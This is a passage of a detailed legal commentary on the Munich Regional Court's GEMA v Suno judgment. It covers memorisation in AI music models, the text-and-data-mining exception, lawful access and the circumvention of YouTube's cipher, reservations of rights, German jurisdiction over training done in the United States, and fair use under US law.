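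Obtaining licences is realistic for six songs whose rights GEMA administers and wants to license. It would be much harder for the millions of recordings in Suno's training data, which have many different owners. A GEMA licence covers the compositions but not the record companies' rights in the recordings. The burden on a developer therefore depends on whether it needs licences only for the songs its model retains or for everything it uses in training. Paragraph 304 of the judgment makes this unclear.

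### What if nobody can prevent memorisation?

In the single sentence of paragraph 304, the chamber holds that the exception does not cover training models on protected works if the state of the art offers no way to prevent memorisation. It cites Pesch's commentary but does not explain how this holding fits with its earlier view that the exception covers the copies needed to prepare the training data.

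On a narrow reading, the chamber decided only that a developer cannot defend the songs in its model by saying that memorisation was unavoidable. The preparatory copies would remain lawful. On a broad reading, unavoidable memorisation takes the whole training process, including those copies, out of the exception.

Suppose a developer in Germany trains a model on a million songs that it can lawfully access and whose owners have not reserved their rights. The model retains 1,000 of them. On the narrow reading, the developer has infringed copyright in those 1,000 songs, but on the broad reading it may have infringed copyright in all one million by copying them for training.

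The wording supports the broad reading, because the chamber referred to "training" and not only to copies in the model. Two paragraphs later, it said licensing was necessary "when" a company uses protected works, without limiting this to works the model retains. On this reading, GEMA's claim that AI providers must obtain licences would be close to correct.

The narrow reading fits the rest of the judgment better. The chamber said without qualification that the exception covers copies made to prepare training data. It justified this by the purpose of those copies, and a developer who converts a song to analyse it has the same purpose whether or not the model later retains the song. The developer also must make these copies before anyone can know what the model will retain. Under the broad reading, the exception would be almost useless for generative AI until someone found a reliable way to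 prevent memorisation.

The choice of reading would also affect who has to prove what. A rightsholder who claims that a model contains an infringing copy has to prove that the model memorised the work, as GEMA did with the six tracks. A developer who relies on an exception generally has to prove that its conditions are met. On the broad reading, a developer might therefore have to show that it could prevent memorisation before it could rely on the exception for any preparatory copy.

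The chamber did not decide whether memorisation can be prevented, so paragraph 304 remains hypothetical. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. This is difficult for music, because a studio version, a live version and a cover are different files that contain the same composition. Some training methods limit how much any single item can influence the parameters, but they usually reduce the model's quality. They also offer less protection if the same melody occurs in fifty recordings.

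The exception can still apply to a model that retains none of its training songs, provided the developer meets the other conditions. The chamber observed in its reasons on US law that not all models memorise their training data (paragraph 531).

Few large models will fit neatly into one category, since memorisation can vary as much from work to work as Cooper and colleagues found for books. On the narrow reading, a court would have to consider each work separately. A developer could also test whether the finished model has memorised well-known songs before storing it in Germany. Filtering the outputs would not be enough, since the copy would remain in the parameters.

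### Why the chamber did not ask the EU court

As a first-instance court, the chamber could decline Suno's request to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must generally refer a question of EU law that it needs to decide, unless the answer is already clear.

In paragraphs 555 to 557, the chamber explained why it did not refer questions to the EU court. On copying, it considered that court's existing decisions sufficient and said that Suno had not reported them correctly. On the exception, it saw no need for a referral because the facts did not fall within Article 4.

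The second reason is circular, because whether a song in a model's parameters falls within Article 4 is itself a question about what Article 4 means. The chamber cited no EU court decision that answers this question. The closest was *Austro-Mechana* (2022), which concerned the exception for private copying and backups in the cloud. The chamber used it to support a technology-neutral interpretation.

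The chamber had a better reason not to ask the EU court about the exception's scope. It had also found that Suno lacked lawful access to the recordings, so the exception would not have applied even if the EU court had given it a wider scope. Lawful access is also a concept of EU law, but the chamber could reasonably avoid a long delay over a question that would not change its result.

A delay was likely because a court in Budapest had already asked the EU court about Article 4 and AI training in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), and that question was still unanswered when the Munich chamber gave judgment. The chamber did not mention the case when it explained why it would not refer questions of its own.

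### *Like Company v Google*

The EU court had not ruled by 16 November 2026, when Schrepel's *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026) described the case as still before it. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar had delivered an opinion on 3 November, though it was planned for September, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*. An Advocate General proposes a solution before the judges decide, and they often follow it but do not have to. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) predicted that the judgment would not come before 2027.

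Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, says that Google used its articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini and reproduced them, including a story about bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton, in Gemini's answers. When a user asks about the news, Gemini can retrieve articles from the web and base its answer on them, so a passage in an answer may come from a retrieved article rather than from the model's parameters.

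The Hungarian court asked four questions, two of them about training. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the one about Article 4 the "billion-euro question" for AI training in Europe, but described its connection to the facts of the case as "spurious at best".

Szpunar largely agreed with that criticism. He advised the court to reject both training questions as inadmissible, according to a press release from the EU court (CJEU), *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Like Company also relied on a special right of press publishers that protects only against online uses of their publications. In Szpunar's view, training is not an online use.

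Neither objection would arise in the Suno case, because Suno admitted training on the six songs and GEMA relied on the composers' reproduction right, which is not limited to online uses.

| | Munich chamber | Advocate General Szpunar |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the claimant's works | Undisputed | No evidence |
| Right at issue | Composers' reproduction right | Press publishers' right over online uses |
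| Can Article 4 apply to AI training? | Yes, to the copies that prepare the data | Usually yes, within limits |
| Effect | A first-instance judgment | Advice to the EU court |

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) nevertheless discusses training at length, in case the court wants to answer the hypothetical questions about it. The Advocate General stresses that some of his views on these questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports his general conclusion that Article 4 usually permits training on protected works if developers have lawful access to them and meet other conditions.

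Szpunar and the Munich chamber agree that training can fall under the exception. His conclusion would not by itself help Suno, because the chamber still ruled against the copy in the model. Szpunar also treats the trained model as a separate legal question, since he discusses it apart from the stages before and during training.

Szpunar also tested his interpretation against the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions in EU and international law. An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests. He concluded that exempting copies for training passes all three steps.

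The Munich chamber did not apply this test by name when it discussed the exception, but it raised similar concerns. It found that storing the songs in Suno's model permanently impaired the composers' ability to exploit their works. The two assessments can both be right, because a training copy that nobody hears does little to the market for a song, while a model from which users can obtain a recognisable version may compete with the song.

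A July 2025 Verfassungsblog post predicted that the EU court would decide whether Article 4 covers generative AI training, but could probably avoid deciding whether the model itself is a copy. If the judges follow Szpunar, they will decide neither question.

In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, an association of copyright scholars warns that a rash ruling could push Europe towards a "licensing economy". It fears that multinationals from outside Europe would offer AI as a service, while creators' consent and fair distribution of the revenue remained unresolved. This concern applies most directly to the broad reading of paragraph 304, which would require licences for whole training datasets.

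Schrepel criticises the economic side of Szpunar's Opinion. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them unsourced, and considers the most important to be that publishers can bargain with Google. The Munich chamber also assumed that bargaining was possible when it told Suno to take a licence. Its assumption was safer, because GEMA negotiates for a very large repertoire and had repeatedly offered to license it, but a composer without a collecting society would be in a much weaker position.

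## Did taking the songs from YouTube rule out the exception as well?

The text-and-data-mining exception would not have protected Suno even if it covered copies in a model, because Suno bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher and so lacked lawful access to the songs. LG München I introduced this ground in paragraph 308 with "zudem" ("in addition"), and its reasoning there does not rely on the exception's purpose limit. PPC Land also reads the ruling as giving two independent reasons.

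If an appeal court disagreed with the chamber about the purpose limit, it would therefore also have to reject the finding on access before the exception could help Suno. It would then have to decide whether anyone had validly reserved the rights in the six songs, which the chamber did not decide.

### Listening and downloading

The chamber gave two examples of lawful access, namely works freely accessible on the internet and digital content that the user can reach under a licence. Following Pesch's commentary on section 44b, it contrasted these with works obtained by unlawfully overcoming a barrier.

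The chamber distinguished between access for listening and access for downloading. The six songs seem to fit the first example, since anyone may play them on YouTube free of charge, but YouTube offered them only for listening and used the cipher to prevent downloads. Suno needed files it could keep, so in the chamber's view it had obtained access for downloading unlawfully. The chamber took the same approach when it rejected a separate exception for temporary copies, saying that nobody had lawfully offered Suno the songs for download.

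Section 95a of the German Copyright Act prohibits circumventing effective technical measures that protect a work, unless the rightsholder agrees. Such measures include access controls, encryption and copy controls. The chamber held that the cipher was one of them, citing a November 2024 ruling of the Higher Regional Court Hamburg.

Suno argued that the cipher could not be "effective" because Suno had got past it. The chamber replied that nobody could circumvent a perfect measure, so a law that protected only perfect measures would have no purpose.

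Suno's better argument, which it made under US law, was that the cipher controls copying, not access. Section 95a would still have applied, because it covers both kinds of control. But the condition in the exception is about access, and the chamber's reasoning on this point is weak because it did not explain why a barrier to copying is also a barrier to access. It said that the cipher prevents downloads that go beyond listening, and in the next sentence it called the cipher a measure that can prevent access to a work.

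The chamber also did not explain why a German provision should govern how Suno obtained the recordings, although it assessed the downloads under US law. This probably does not change the result, because the chamber separately found that the circumvention also broke US law.

### Does permission to listen include permission to mine?

Article 4 of the DSM Directive allows someone who can read an article on a public website to copy it for analysis without the publisher's permission. Suno could likewise argue that it had lawful access to "Forever Young" as a listener, so the exception allowed it to make the copy it needed for analysis. If lawful access always required permission to download, the exception would be almost useless.

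The wording of the directive gives this objection some support. The research exception in Article 3 applies to works to which its beneficiaries "have lawful access", while Article 4 refers to "lawfully accessible works". Read literally, Article 4 depends only on whether the work is open to the public, and all six songs were. But recital 18 limits the Article 4 exception to works that the user accesses lawfully. That fits the chamber's approach of looking at how Suno itself had obtained the songs.

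EU law also treats lawful access and technical locks as separate matters. Under Article 7(2) of the DSM Directive and Article 6(4) of the InfoSoc Directive, a rightsholder who uses technical measures must give people who benefit from a mining exception the means to use it, provided they have legal access to the work. This rule assumes that someone can have legal access to a work while a lock still prevents copying. The chamber did not discuss the rule, which weakens its inference from the cipher to unlawful access.

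But the rule does not justify what Suno did, because it lets a person with legal access ask for a way past a technical measure but does not permit that person to circumvent it. The chamber's result is therefore easier to defend on the narrower ground that a developer who unlawfully circumvents a technical measure to get a file has not accessed that file lawfully, even if the developer was free to hear the song. This would leave the exception intact for ordinary web pages, where no such measure stops a person who can read the page from copying it.

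The narrower basis would still leave some cases unclear. A developer could record a song as it plays on YouTube, without looking for the hidden address of the file. The chamber did not have to decide whether that would circumvent the cipher.

The chamber's reasoning could also affect researchers, because the German research exception in section 60d requires lawful access too. A university that ripped songs from YouTube to study pop harmony would lose the exception's protection, even though rightsholders could not have prevented the copying by reserving their rights. The university would have to ask for a way to make the copies.

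The chamber cited no decision of the EU Court of Justice on what lawful access means, so this part of the ruling is open to challenge on the law. The facts are harder to challenge, because Suno did not dispute circumventing the cipher. In *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Morrison Foerster reports the finding on access but expects the appeal to focus on whether GEMA's prompts were simple and open-ended.

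### Had anyone reserved the rights?

The exception also gives way to a valid reservation of rights, which must be machine-readable for works online. GEMA told the court that four things amounted to such a reservation, three of them on YouTube:

| Alleged reservation | GEMA's argument | Suno's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on the legal information page of GEMA's website | It was in the correct form, and GEMA's contracts with authors gave it the authority | It was not machine-readable, programs collecting songs would not find it there, and it was not linked to particular works |
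| YouTube's robots.txt file | It barred crawlers, in a recognised machine-readable format | The line "Disallow: /file_download" was missing until at least June 2025 |
| YouTube's terms of use | They prohibited scraping (automated collection of content) | There was no reservation anywhere on YouTube |
| The rolling cipher | It had the same meaning as a machine-readable reservation | There was no reservation anywhere on YouTube |

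In a robots.txt file, a website's operator lists the parts of the site that automated programs should not visit. Suno also objected to all three items on YouTube, arguing that YouTube held only non-exclusive rights in the songs and so could not reserve rights that belonged to others, and that GEMA had not shown that it had authorised YouTube to do so.

All of this comes from the parties' arguments in paragraphs 48 to 50, 66, 91 and 92, and the chamber adopted none of it. The chamber recorded as undisputed that GEMA had placed a notice on its website. But in its reasons on the exception, it did not say whether that notice was valid, whether YouTube could reserve rights in the songs, or whether YouTube had done so. The ruling is therefore not authority on whether a notice on a collecting society's website is enough.

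The dates would matter if a higher court had to decide these questions, because Suno says it had finished collecting the recordings by mid-2024. The judgment in GEMA's case against OpenAI, LG München I (2025), records that GEMA changed its standard contract in May 2022 so that members gave it the power to reserve their rights. In 2023 it began requiring its online licensees to declare reservations too. GEMA could therefore have had the authority it needed in time.

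GEMA also relied on the supplementary agreements for the six songs, but these are less useful here because the first signatures date from September 2024, by which time Suno says it had finished collecting. According to Suno, the obligation on licensees is also limited, because the tariff that GEMA cited covers only live and linear streams, not songs that users choose on YouTube.

If Suno is right about the robots.txt file, the missing line appeared about a year too late to affect the six songs. But Suno's reply addressed only that line, while GEMA argued that the file barred crawlers. A court would need to see the whole file as it stood when Suno downloaded each song.

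GEMA's argument that the cipher counts as a reservation is the weakest of the four. A reservation is a declaration, and the cipher only prevents downloading. It also stops fans from saving songs to play offline, so it does not show that the rightsholder objects to mining in particular. GEMA did not need this argument, because bypassing the cipher already ruled out lawful access.

### Who has to prove a reservation?

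GEMA said that Suno had to prove there was no reservation, or at least explain where it had obtained each song, who had published it there and whether that source carried a reservation. Suno said that GEMA had to prove that a machine-readable reservation existed for each of the six songs when Suno downloaded it. The chamber did not decide who was right.

Section 44b(3) permits mining *only if* the rightsholder has not reserved the right. This wording favours GEMA, because it makes the absence of a reservation a condition of the exception, and a defendant who relies on an exception generally has to prove its conditions. Suno could reply that it is very hard to prove that no reservation exists, and that a rightsholder knows best what it has declared and where.

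GEMA's minimum demand is a sensible compromise. Only the developer knows where it obtained a recording, and once it names the source, the rightsholder can look for a reservation there. The source also determines what form the reservation must take. If Suno had copied a song from a CD, a printed notice might have been enough, which is why GEMA wanted to know whether Suno had used physical sources.

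The burden of proof could decide many cases about AI training. Websites change often, so years later neither side may be able to show what a page or a robots.txt file contained on the day of the download, and the side with the burden would then lose.

### What the Hamburg court required of a reservation

The Higher Regional Court Hamburg did rule on the form of a reservation, in the LAION case on 10 December 2025 (5 U 104/24). Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes the decision as the first in which a court seriously examined what "machine-readable" means for AI.

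The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures from a picture agency's website. In 2021, the website's terms prohibited using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access its content for any purpose. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains that the court accepted that this ban covered LAION's automated download, although it did not mention text and data mining by name. The ban failed as a reservation of rights only because it was not machine-readable.

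According to HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court did not require a reservation to be in a particular format, but a program must be able to recognise it and act on it automatically. The agency had written its ban in ordinary English, so a program would have had to interpret the text to determine that it covered mining. The court found that the technology to do this did not exist in 2021.

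The result therefore depends on the date. By 2023, when Suno says it started collecting recordings, language models could interpret a sentence like the agency's. The same words might have been machine-readable by then, at least for a company that was itself developing AI. The Hamburg test would then affect GEMA's arguments differently:

- **GEMA's own notice** might pass the test of form, but Suno's objection to its location would remain. A program that collects songs from YouTube has no reason to visit GEMA's website.
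- **YouTube's terms of use** were on the right website. Recital 18 of the DSM Directive also mentions a website's terms and conditions as a possible machine-readable means of reserving rights.
- **The robots.txt file** would have the least difficulty with form, because website operators write such files for programs to read. The dispute would be about what it contained at the time.

Kneschke's case also bears on Suno's argument that YouTube could not reserve rights for others. Kneschke had not written the ban himself but, according to the first-instance judgment, published by Dalloz Actualité (2024), he argued that the picture agency's declaration counted as his own because the agency distributed the picture for him. The Dutch case note *Kneschke/LAION* (2025) reports that the Regional Court Hamburg addressed reservations by licence holders in passing and regarded them as valid. This would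 help GEMA only up to a point, because an agency that markets a photograph for its author has a closer connection to the author's rights than a platform that only has permission to stream a song.

The Hamburg ruling is not final. The Hamburg court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to its press release *KI und Urheberrecht*. It did so because the case raises legal questions of fundamental importance that the Federal Court has not yet answered, according to heise's *AI Training*. HLC lists the appeal as pending.

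The Federal Court may not need to address reservations, however, because the Hamburg court held that LAION could also rely on the research exception. If the Federal Court agrees, LAION will win whether or not the agency's ban was machine-readable.

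## Why could a Munich court judge training done in the United States?

Suno is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and trained its model entirely in the United States. GEMA nevertheless asked a German court to rule on that training. According to GEMA, no European court had previously ruled on AI training done in the United States.

Jurisdiction determines which court may hear a claim, choice of law determines which country's law that court applies, and enforcement concerns where the winner can make the loser comply. These three questions can involve different countries. The Munich chamber applied US law to Suno's training, and GEMA may still need an American court's help to enforce that part of the judgment.

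The courts of a company's home country can normally hear claims about everything it has done. Courts elsewhere usually hear only claims about acts or harm on their own territory. Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that section 32 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, the ordinary rule for torts (civil wrongs such as copyright infringement), would have let the Munich court judge Suno's acts in Germany but not the training.

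### How the German acts brought in the American ones

Germany has no separate code on when its courts may hear cases against defendants from outside the EU, and no treaty covered this dispute. German courts therefore rely on their rules of local jurisdiction, which were written to decide between courts in, for example, Munich and Hamburg. If a German court has local jurisdiction under those rules, it also has international jurisdiction, a principle lawyers call "double functionality". The Federal Court of Justice has applied this principle to a venue rule in the Insurance Contract Act, so it is not limited to the Code of Civil Procedure.

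GEMA relied on section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act, which has two relevant parts:

- Under subsection 1, a collecting society must sue either where the infringement took place or where the infringer has its seat.
- Under subsection 2, if this makes different courts competent for several disputes with the same infringer, the society may bring all its claims before one of them.

LG München I applied these rules in paragraphs 113 to 134. GEMA alleged that Suno offered its generator throughout Germany, including in Munich. A coherent allegation is enough to establish jurisdiction, and Suno did not contest jurisdiction over the German acts. The chamber then used subsection 2 to extend its jurisdiction to the training in the United States. It held that the infringements can differ as long as the infringer is the same.

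### The travelling promoter

The rule dates from the 1960s, when the typical infringer put on dances or concerts without a licence. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Verwertungsgesellschaften auf dem Gebiet des Urheberrechts* (1962), a government bill, contains an almost identical subsection 2 and explains that a new rule on jurisdiction was necessary because courts at GEMA's seat had been accepting its lawsuits over unlicensed performances anywhere in West Germany. Promoters had to travel there or hire a lawyer, usually at a cost out of proportion to the sum GEMA wanted. Many had nobody to represent them and lost by default.

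The bill moved these cases to the place of infringement, and subsection 2 made this easier for GEMA. The chamber quotes the drafters' example of a promoter who moves from town to town and repeatedly infringes copyright. GEMA could bring one suit against such a promoter instead of one in every town.

Suno argued that the wording, purpose and history of the rule all precluded applying it to purely foreign acts. In its view, subsection 2 lets a society choose between courts only if international jurisdiction already exists on another basis.

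The chamber replied that the drafters had deliberately worded the rule in general terms. It cited a 1969 decision of the Federal Court of Justice to support its view that the rule is not limited to travelling promoters. It also took subsection 2 to be meant to make it easier to pursue someone who infringes in several places.

The rule's drafting history helps Suno more than the chamber acknowledged. The drafters were describing a problem between German towns, and extending their rule to acts in another country is a bigger step than extending it to other kinds of infringer. They also wanted to spare defendants a lawsuit far from home. But they were concerned about small promoters who could not afford to defend themselves. Suno was hardly in that position, and it had to defend the German claims in Munich anyway.

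### Which courts are the "different courts"?

The chamber said that the wording of section 131 does not require every infringement to take place in Germany. At least one must take place there, because otherwise no German court would have jurisdiction.

Subsection 2 is difficult to apply here because it requires that subsection 1 make "different courts" competent. For the training, subsection 1 points only to the United States, where Suno trained its model and has its seat, but a German statute cannot give an American court jurisdiction.

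Lutzi (2026) raised this problem the day after the hearing in *Muscles from Munich*, a post on the academic blog *Conflict of Laws* that the judgment cites. He noted that training may have only one place of infringement, but that subsection 2 requires only that several courts be competent for disputes with the same infringer. Other infringements, such as streaming the generated tracks in Germany, could therefore count. Suno offered its generator across Germany, so on this reading courts in many German towns were competent for the German acts, and GEMA could bring "all claims" before one of them, including the claim over training in the United States. This is the best textual argument for the chamber's result, although the chamber did not state it explicitly.

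Suno also argued that courts should interpret exceptions to a defendant's home jurisdiction narrowly. The chamber said that the decisions Suno cited contain no such principle and only prevent a court with jurisdiction over torts from also hearing other kinds of claim. The chamber was wrong about one of them, *Kalfelis* (1988), in which the EU Court of Justice said that such exceptions must be interpreted restrictively. However, the EU court was interpreting a European convention on jurisdiction, while the chamber was applying national rules to an American company.

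Suno also cited a 1965 decision of the Federal Court of Justice to show that a defendant has a special interest in litigating at home. The chamber read the decision as establishing only that a party may appeal on the ground that a court wrongly assumed international jurisdiction. If that reading is right, Suno can ask the Higher Regional Court to reconsider the whole question of jurisdiction.

### Is the connection with Germany strong enough?

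Suno said that this use of section 131 also violated international law, under which copyright is a matter for the country that grants the protection. The chamber answered that this principle determines which law applies, not which court can hear the case. It added that a state's power to enforce judgments is strictly limited to its own territory, but that a genuine link to the state is enough for it to make rules and judge cases.

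The chamber found that link in the "protective principle", which allows a state to act against threats to its important interests. States usually invoke this principle against acts such as espionage or counterfeiting their currency. In a few sentences, the chamber applied it to the collective management of copyright, without explaining why that interest is comparable.

The Federal Court of Justice requires a sufficient connection with Germany under a different rule, section 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets claimants sue where a defendant has assets. The chamber did not decide whether section 131 also requires one, because it found three connections anyway: GEMA has its seat in Germany, most of the authors are German, and the acts in the two countries are closely related.

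Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this reasoning "hardly convincing". A claimant's seat is generally irrelevant to international jurisdiction, and the authors' nationality should not matter when the rights are American. The chamber did not distinguish between German and foreign authors, which suggests that nationality was not decisive.

These criticisms are fair, but the third connection is stronger than the other two. Suno's training in the United States produced the model that it stored in Germany, and the same tracks were evidence for both claims, so two separate trials would have examined many of the same facts. Freshfields describes the infringements as completely separate, which is correct for the legal rights but less accurate for the facts.

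Whether the infringing acts must be related will matter more in other cases. Suppose an American company plays one unlicensed song at a trade fair in Munich and also runs an unlicensed radio station in Texas. If section 131 requires only that the infringer be the same, GEMA could sue over both in Munich. Requiring the acts to be related would exclude the radio station but not Suno's training, so a higher court could add that requirement without changing the result in Suno's case.

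### Why record companies cannot do the same

Section 131 applies only to collecting societies. A record company could sue Suno in Munich over copies of its recordings on German servers, but it could not use this provision to add a claim about the training in the United States. A composer who sues alone could not use it either.

The chamber justified the difference by the special position of collecting societies, whose only purpose is to manage rights for many people and which the law regulates closely. It concluded that German jurisdiction would not become excessive. It cited Lutzi, who mentions the societies' duty to grant licences on appropriate terms, but he was more cautious than the citation suggests. He called the result a "clearly exorbitant" forum, meaning one with too weak a connection to the dispute, because it lets a society sue at home, and he said only that the nature of collecting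 societies might justify it.

The duty to license protects users from a society that refuses to deal with them, but it is less clear why that duty should determine where a society can sue over foreign acts. The chamber's efficiency argument is more persuasive, since a society that manages the rights of thousands of authors would otherwise have to bring many related lawsuits.

Composers can benefit indirectly from the provision by transferring their AI rights to GEMA, as several did in the supplementary agreements for this case. The provision covers infringements of rights that a society administers, so other rightsholders could in principle do the same through their own societies. The chamber saw no danger of abuse where GEMA merely enforces a composer's claim, as it did for the two Alphaville songs, because GEMA must have a legitimate interest of its own.

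Transnational Litigation Blog presents the rule as part of a German policy of protecting authors as the weaker party and compares it to a French provision for composers of film music. But it wrongly says that section 131 allows a lawsuit at the collecting society's seat, when the statute refers to the infringer's seat. If the blog were right, GEMA could sue at home without showing any infringement in Germany, which is the practice the drafters set out to end.

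*KI-Nutzungen am Beispiel von Audio* (Welp, 2026), a presentation by GEMA's general counsel three days before the hearing, argues that copying works onto American servers puts European AI companies at a disadvantage. It presents section 131(2) as the answer to Suno's argument that only US law, with its fair use defence, applies to the training. The provision only partly answers that argument, because it allowed GEMA to sue in a German court but did not make German law apply.

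GEMA also argued, as a fallback, that the court had jurisdiction under section 23. Suno replied that section 131 is exclusive and so rules out section 23, and the chamber did not have to decide the point. Lutzi reports that, in other contexts, some authors treat rules of this kind as exclusive only within Germany. If a higher court rejects the chamber's use of section 131, GEMA could use that argument to rely on section 23, but it would have to show that Suno has assets in Germany and that the claim is sufficiently connected with the country.

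### American law in a German courtroom

The EU rule that led the chamber to apply each country's copyright law to the acts there is Article 8 of the Rome II Regulation, which also covers countries outside the EU. It reflects the territorial nature of copyright: the composers of "Forever Young" hold a separate copyright in each country that protects the song, and nobody can infringe the German one by copying the song in Massachusetts. Other questions in the American part of the case remained subject to German law:

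| Question about the training claim | Applicable law |
|---|---|
| May the Munich court hear it? | German rules on jurisdiction |
| Did the composers transfer their rights to GEMA? | German contract law |
| How do the judges weigh the evidence? | German procedural law |
| Did Suno infringe copyright, and what can GEMA demand? | US copyright law |

German law governed GEMA's contracts with authors because the chamber regarded managing the rights as the characteristic part of those contracts, and GEMA, which undertakes that work, is based in Germany. The rule on evidence had a larger effect. The chamber found under German procedure that the model had memorised the songs, then used that finding when it applied US law. In an American court, GEMA could have demanded internal documents from Suno before trial, and a jury might have decided the disputed facts.

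### How the judges established US law

Under section 293 of the Code of Civil Procedure, German judges must determine the relevant foreign law themselves, including how foreign courts apply it. They may appoint an expert or do their own research, and should consider the time and cost of each. Lutzi had expected that the court might first rule only on jurisdiction and then order expert evidence on US law.

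Suno asked for such an expert, but the chamber refused, as it had refused experts on music and technology. It used the US Copyright Act, American decisions that the parties had submitted, and the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. The chamber said that if foreign practice doesn't answer the question in a particular case, German judges can and must interpret the foreign law themselves.

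Commentators disagree about the result. Transnational Litigation Blog counts 31 pages on US law in the 137-page judgment and says the court has a solid understanding of that law, but notes that the court's assessment of fair use is disputed. Freshfields thinks the lack of an expert may have impaired the analysis, because fair use is notoriously difficult.

Judges who read English can find the American statute and the leading cases without help. An expert in American law could not have given the chamber a settled answer on AI training, because American courts had not yet reached one. But someone with experience of American litigation could have told the chamber how judges there usually weigh the fair use factors and what evidence of market harm they expect.

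The refusal could matter more if the case reaches the Federal Court of Justice. That court does not review how lower courts interpret foreign law, but it does review whether they took adequate steps to establish what that law is. The Higher Regional Court can reconsider the interpretation of American law.

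## Why was the training not fair use under US law?

LG München I held that fair use did not excuse Suno's training copies, because Suno's generator had produced recognisable versions of the six songs. In June 2025 two American judges had ruled that AI developers could train on copyrighted books. The chamber distinguished both rulings because neither case had evidence of comparable outputs. That difference is real, but nearly every step of the chamber's fair use reasoning depends on it.

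### The copies

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act gives copyright owners the exclusive right to reproduce their work "in copies or phonorecords". A phonorecord is any object that fixes sounds so that people can hear them, directly or with a machine, and this includes an audio file on a server. LG München I relied on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a US appeals court held that copies made only as an intermediate step still count as reproductions.

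The statute's definition of "fixed" covers only copies made by the author or with the author's authority, so on a literal reading a pirate could never make an infringing copy. The chamber called this limit astonishing and noted that it is ignored in American practice.

The chamber also found that the copying was not too trivial to matter, because listeners could clearly recognise the songs in the generated tracks. It could have relied more simply on the fact that Suno had copied the songs in full.

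### The four factors

Suno therefore needed a defence. Under section 107, a judge deciding whether a use is fair must consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part is
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

Judges weigh the factors together. For years, most of them focused mainly on whether a use was "transformative", meaning that it had a new purpose or character. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court held that a use can be more or less transformative, and that judges must balance how transformative it is against its commercial nature. They must also consider what justifies the specific use. If the original and the new use have much the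 same purpose and the new use is commercial, the first factor will probably count against the defendant.

### What the judges decided in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* describes *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* as the US rulings that AI providers rely on most. In both cases, authors sued the developer of a language model in a federal court in California. The chamber summarised the two rulings at length before it turned to Suno:

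| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *GEMA v Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in evidence | No infringing outputs alleged | At most 50 words and punctuation marks from the books | A recognisable version of each song |
| Source of the works | Bought books and pirated copies | Several, including a pirate library | Stream-ripping from YouTube |
| Effect of an unlawful source | Pirated copies kept for a central library infringed | Did not rule out fair use | Counted heavily against Suno |
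| Market harm | General competition from new texts was not enough | Such competition could be enough, but the authors had no evidence | Recognisable tracks could replace the songs |
| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes | No |

The chamber read *Bartz* as meaning that infringing outputs would have changed the judge's view of the training. The judge's own words are less clear. He wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if the outputs had been infringing, and that they "could bring such a case" if outputs ever became infringing. He may have meant only that the authors could then sue over the outputs, even if the training remained fair use. The law firm SKW Schwarz reports him as saying that the outcome would have been different, which goes further than his words allow.

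The *Bartz* judge also assumed, for the purposes of his ruling, that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books. He still found the training to be fair use, in a case where Anthropic's filters kept the text from users. A developer with effective filters could therefore win on memorisation in California but lose in Munich, where the chamber would treat the model itself as a copy.

*Kadrey* supports the chamber more clearly. The judge wrote that Meta's model would threaten the market for the books if it could generate significant portions of them, because "people would read those outputs instead". He was discussing whether the training was fair, so he would have counted such outputs against the training itself.

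Suno argued that its case resembled *Kadrey*, where the plaintiffs' expert had made the model reproduce small excerpts in 60% of attempts and the judge had still accepted Meta's safeguards. GEMA proved a far lower rate for "Atemlos", at one track from 176 prompts. But the chamber focused on how much of a work the model reproduced rather than how often. A track with the verse and chorus of "Forever Young" is a version of the song, whereas fifty words of a novel do not replace the novel.

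### What were the training copies for?

On the first factor, Suno argued that it had copied the songs only to extract information about musical style and structure. It said it wanted to build a tool for making new music, not to let people hear the originals.

The chamber accepted that training a music generator can "undoubtedly" be transformative. But for these six songs, the generator had produced substantially similar music, which people could listen to, save and publish like the originals. Suno's intentions were irrelevant because *Warhol* requires courts to judge a use's purpose objectively.

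The chamber contrasted this with two American cases about image search engines. The search engines showed thumbnails of photographs, which the courts found served to direct people to websites, not to give aesthetic pleasure. Suno's tracks had no such separate function, nor were they parody, which can justify borrowing from a song.

Suno's subscriptions made the use commercial. The free accounts did not change this, because extensive use requires payment. The chamber added that Suno had exploited the songs without paying the usual price, a test the Supreme Court applied in *Harper & Row* (1985).

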